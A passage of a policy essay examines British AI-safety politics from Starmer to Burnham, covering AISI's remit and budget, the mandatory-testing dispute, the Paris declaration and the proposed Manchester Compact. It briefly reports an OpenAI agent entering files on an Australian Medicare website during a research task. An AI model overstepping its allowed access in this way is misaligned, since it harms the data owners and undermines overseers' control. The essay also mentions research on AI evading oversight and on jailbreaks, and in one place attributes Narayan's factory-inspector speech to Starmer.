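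He started from the fact that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. The committee agrees, and describes the developers as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is in some tension with Byrne's reply to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, though they can both be true. Britain can decide what a Californian company may sell to a British hospital, even though it cannot govern how that company trains a model. Sales rules would do little about Chinese open-weight models, which a British user can download without buying anything.

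Constantin reports that Reynolds also argued that a country with rules but no AI companies to apply them to is no better off than one with the companies and no rules. This fits badly with his fear about access, because a British law that bound nobody would give no developer a reason to stay away. His argument makes sense only if the law would bind companies that sell in Britain and they would rather leave than comply. So the disagreement is about how much the British market is worth to them and how much compliance would cost.

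Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. She takes this as proof that regulation reduces access. But Britain reached 7 per cent without a frontier law, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain that figure. The difference between Britain and the EU is one release in 25, and some of those releases were only delayed. However, the EU is a much larger market, and a company that accepts rules to sell there might not do so for Britain alone.

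Whether a law would drive companies away also depends on what it requires. A company is unlikely to leave Britain because it has to report serious incidents or not retaliate against whistleblowers, but it might leave over a power to stop a launch or a compulsory test with no time limit. Reynolds's argument is therefore good against two or three of the committee's proposals and weak against the rest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended a narrow, flexible bill on frontier safety, with the technical details left for later. Such a bill would avoid much of the problem.

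His argument also counts against his own government's amendment, which, if Smith has read the clause correctly, would let ministers make foreign developers test their models. That power could put companies off in the way he fears.

The hardest part of the dispute is AISI's early access to American tools. Constantin relays a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose this access if there is a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argued that AISI should not become a regulator because developers would stop trusting it as an independent technical body. The committee answers that the access is already insecure. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so they do not have to show AISI a model before release, tell it about an incident or act when it disagrees with their own safety assessment.

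Events support the committee on this point. Anthropic has released a model that AISI had not tested first. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" AISI's access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The negotiations worked, at least for a time, since AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October. But the arrangement is not secure, because ministers had to rescue it within two years of promising to put AISI into law.

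Still, a law could not simply replace voluntary cooperation. AISI now sees some models before their developers release them anywhere. Parliament could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it cannot delay a launch in America. A developer that resented the law could release its model there first and give AISI access afterwards. By then criminals could be using the model, and if its weights were open, nobody could recall it. Reynolds is therefore right that cooperation can secure testing before a model is released anywhere, which a British statute cannot. His case for leaving incident reporting voluntary is much weaker, because a company can report an incident in Britain without changing its plans elsewhere.

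Both sides want international rules. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on how to use it to secure a global convention on AI safety. A convention would meet Reynolds's objection to acting alone. But Parliament would have to turn any binding duties into British law, so ministers would still need a bill much like the one Labour promised in 2024.

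## Whether the speech was a turn away from safety

In Fortune, Jeremy Kahn summed up the change of mood as "'Safety' is out, 'Action' is in". Murphy's sketch of the launch described "a striking change from the rhetoric of Rishi Sunak", though he based this on the word "blockers", which Starmer did not use. Supporters of the plan also saw a shift. In *UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan Offers a Promising Pathway*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, Bhatti (2025) listed "an excessive focus on AI safety" among Britain's past mistakes and called the plan "a welcome and much-needed shift".

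The government encouraged the view that the speech was a turn away from safety. Its press release advertised "a marked move from the previous government's approach", but the move it described was Starmer putting the weight of Whitehall behind the AI industry. The contrast was with a government that had done less for business, and the release did not mention doing less about safety. BusinessCloud reported that the Conservatives had been "targeting AI with heavy regulation", which is wrong.

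Other experts did not see a retreat from safety. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, said the plan recognised that safety and proportionate regulation could set Britain apart. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had almost the opposite worry to Kahn's and wanted ministers to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and deal with broader harms. Just Security also complained that the government understood responsible AI "largely in narrow AI safety terms".

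These critics used "safety" in different senses. To some it means preventing catastrophes, such as AI-designed weapons or systems that escape human control. To others it also covers biased decisions, invasions of privacy and everyday errors. Starmer's government largely kept working on catastrophic risks but lost interest in these other harms.

### Sunak's record

Sunak's reputation for safety rests mainly on founding AISI in 2023 and hosting a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Nover recalls in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the United States, the EU, China and about two dozen others signed the resulting declaration. It was voluntary, and Sunak, who already described his approach to regulation as "pro-innovation", did not call for legislation to back it up. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) mentions widespread rumours late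 in the Conservatives' time in office that they were planning an AI safety law, but they never produced one.

Starmer, then, had little AI safety law to turn away from. He went further than Sunak by promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but like Sunak he left office without passing any. His hesitation also began well before the speech. Nover reports that the government pulled an AI bill from the King's Speech of July 2024 at the last minute, without saying why. One technology executive suspected that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative".

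Nover also collected two forecasts that month from analysts at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Scott Bade expected Starmer to continue Sunak's international work but dial it down "a peg or two", which was about right for Starmer's first year. Nick Reiners expected him to worry less about human extinction and more about short-term harms such as bias, but within eight months Starmer's government had told AISI not to work on bias.

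### What Starmer said about safety

The safety passage comes about a third of the way into the speech. Starmer acknowledged that change on this scale could be worrying, "particularly when experts warn about safety risks". He said that "the last government was right to establish the world's leading AI Safety Institute" and that "we will build on that". He announced that Britain would lead an international safety test later that month, and promised, "We will make sure this technology is safe."

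He then said where he differed from Sunak. "I don't think that's the limit of what the state should do", he said, and a moment later, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". He was criticising Sunak for doing too little beyond safety, and proposing to add an industrial policy to the safety policy he had inherited. Quoting only the words about not focusing on safety reverses his meaning.

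Critics have a better case with a passage near the end of the speech. Starmer said that new technology provokes "a sort of fear, an inhibition", and that people miss a massive opportunity "because of fears of a small risk". He said the "far bigger risk" was that those who don't go for it would be "left behind by those who do". Just Security criticised this as patronising and said it framed caution as a hindrance.

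Starmer was talking about public services, which he had just said needed to be bolder, and he drew on his experience of leading the Crown Prosecution Service. The "small risk" was the kind that makes a manager refuse to try a new tool. He was not comparing economic decline with the dangers of frontier AI, or calling those dangers small. But the objection to Clifford's bet applies here too, because claimants would bear much of the risk that a benefits office takes with AI.

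The speech did change the emphasis, since Starmer gave safety a few lines and spent most of his time on growth and public services. In his foreword to the UK government's January 2026 progress update, he described "the task we set ourselves a year ago" as "supporting growth while upholding the highest standards of safety". That description gives safety more weight than the speech did, though he had mentioned both aims in it.

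### Two recommendations out of 50

Kahn counted two recommendations on safety among Clifford's 50 in the UK government's Action Plan. The count is fair if it includes only recommendations whose main purpose is safety. Number 23 is to "support and grow" AISI, and number 29 is to invest in AI assurance, meaning tools that check whether a system works as its maker claims. Number 29 also includes more money for AISI's grants to outside safety researchers. Number 5, on data-centre risks, and number 26, on guidance to regulators, touch on safety, as does number 20, which suggests recruiting elite researchers for AISI and other employers.

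But counting recommendations is a poor way to measure priorities. Ministers had asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities, and AISI already existed. Recommendation 23 also mattered more than most, because in it Clifford asked the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He wanted any such regulation to preserve the trust AISI had built with developers.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that ministers set aside £2 billion in 2025 to carry out the plan, including £240 million for AISI. AISI alone therefore accounted for 12 per cent of the money, whereas Kahn's two recommendations are 4 per cent of the list. UK Sovereign AI was to get up to twice as much as AISI.

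### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle renamed AISI at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a month after Starmer had promised to build on it. As the news came out, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI would stop monitoring societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on the "potential for AI running amok". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that it had focused on security from the start.

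Kyle's speech soon disproved the part about AI running amok. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Earlier in the speech he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", so a reporter could have cited it for either view. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

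Meyer was closer to the truth on societal risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalls that Sunak had wanted AISI to study everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", while his department said that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements could be true only if AISI had never done much on bias, but Meyer notes that it had invited grant applications on the subject.

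Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone else would now deal with these harms. Kyle answered in his letter that his department was doing so, through its work on assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The scheme is useful because it supports new ways to reduce bias, but it does not replace a public body that can test the leading models for bias.

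The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept some of its work on society, including research on how AI could influence people's opinions and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads. It also lists among its research areas alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that may not), and whether a model could copy itself or evade human oversight. These are the central problems in preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Critics were right that the new name marked a narrower remit, but AISI dropped its work on bias and free speech while continuing its work on extreme risks. It also added a team on criminal misuse.

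### Staff and money

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which fits the new emphasis on security. But its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about catastrophic risk, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

AISI's work also continued. *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays figures given to Parliament in April 2026, when AISI had tested more than 30 models. AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025. Its testers found that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to hours.

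The budget is less reassuring. The UK government had agreed to Clifford's request to grow AISI, but the technology department's plans (DSIT, 2025) give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9 per cent cut in cash, and if inflation averages 2 per cent, the 2029/30 budget will be worth about 16 per cent less than the 2025/26 one. Over the same period, the department planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford had chaired, from £184 million to £400 million.

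AISI is still well funded by international standards, with a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, ABC News, 2026). Starmer's government protected AISI but did not expand it as frontier models became more capable, although testing more models with more abilities presumably costs more. Starmer had said "we will build on that", but he did not keep that promise on funding.

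### The Paris declaration

In the same week as the renaming, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* says 60 countries signed, promising to make AI open, inclusive and ethical, to ensure its development was safe and trustworthy, and to make it sustainable "for people and the planet".

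A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same reasons almost word for word in a letter to Lord Effingham. On this account, Britain thought the text was too weak. JD Vance, the American vice president, had complained at the summit about too much regulation, and the Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused to sign for "apparently contrary reasons".

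LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman as saying that the Paris declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". "Opportunity" was the government's word for growth, and it was also Vance's theme in Paris. The spokesman denied that the decision not to sign had anything to do with the United States.

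The denial is hard to test, but others had doubts at the time. Birtwistle told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners, a reason ministers had not given. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI.

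Britain still cooperated at the summit, signing separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability. The declaration it declined to sign was mostly about access, inclusion and sustainability, and signing it would have done little to control dangerous models. The refusal is better evidence that Starmer wanted to stay close to Washington than that he had stopped caring about safety, though even the Washington motive is inferred from the timing.

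### From Starmer to Burnham

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by 24 July 2026. IT之家 dates Kanishka Narayan's appointment as AI minister to 20 July, so the handover probably happened around then. Narayan had been a junior technology minister under Starmer since September 2025. Patrick Vallance, whom Burnham chose to chair a new AI taskforce, had been Starmer's science minister.

The new government began by talking about growth. In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, its announcement of the taskforce, Burnham hoped that AI would "power a new industrial revolution". Apart from Narayan's promise to "secure our country", ministers said almost nothing about risk. But they moved AISI from the technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brought it closer to Burnham.

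The tone changed in the autumn, after a run of alarming news. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) recalls an incident from June, when one of OpenAI's agents, at work on research into health statistics, got into files on a Medicare website run by Australia's government. By late September, when *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Narayan's views, people were warning of an "extinction-level event". In his first weeks in office, Burnham sounded much like Starmer had, which suggests that events did more than the change of prime minister to make safety the top priority again.

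### Narayan and the factory inspectors

Narayan set out the new position at Imperial College London on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public "a non-negotiable priority", promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said he wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like Australia's. Carrillo quotes his advice to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

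Starmer opened by saying that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. This is a good argument for AISI, but Britain's position on AI is the reverse, because it has more than a hundred inspectors and no law on frontier AI for them to enforce.

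His practical measures were mostly defensive. In a statement to Parliament that day, Narayan said that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension of the work. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. Such verification matters for any international agreement because governments are unlikely to trust promises they cannot check.

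### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his main principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He particularly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement, and told the MPs that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI had written to him about the danger, and he asked it to publish the letter that afternoon.

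He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for the G20 to sign at its summit in November 2027. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

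Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much would go on testing, but even a tenth of the £500 million would equal ten months of AISI's planned budget.

Burnham's speech reversed the tone of Starmer's, but the change in policy is much smaller. Starmer had promised safety before moving on to his main subject, while Burnham made loss of control the main subject. Burnham's government still wants the data centres and still has no frontier AI law. His Compact would have developers report incidents and accept independent checks, neither of which Britain requires at home. Six days after he spoke, his business secretary, Reynolds, argued against making independent testing a legal duty.

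Burnham could act quickly because AISI had kept its staff and its research on loss of control through Starmer's time in office. Burnham relied on it for the warning, for the technical standards he wants other countries to discuss, and for the help he is offering them. AISI's survival is evidence against the idea that Starmer abandoned safety, but it does not show that he did enough, since Starmer also left it with a shrinking budget and no legal powers.

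The Compact's prospects depend heavily on the United States. In September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that America already had one. If he refuses to sign, the agreement will not include the country where most leading developers are based.
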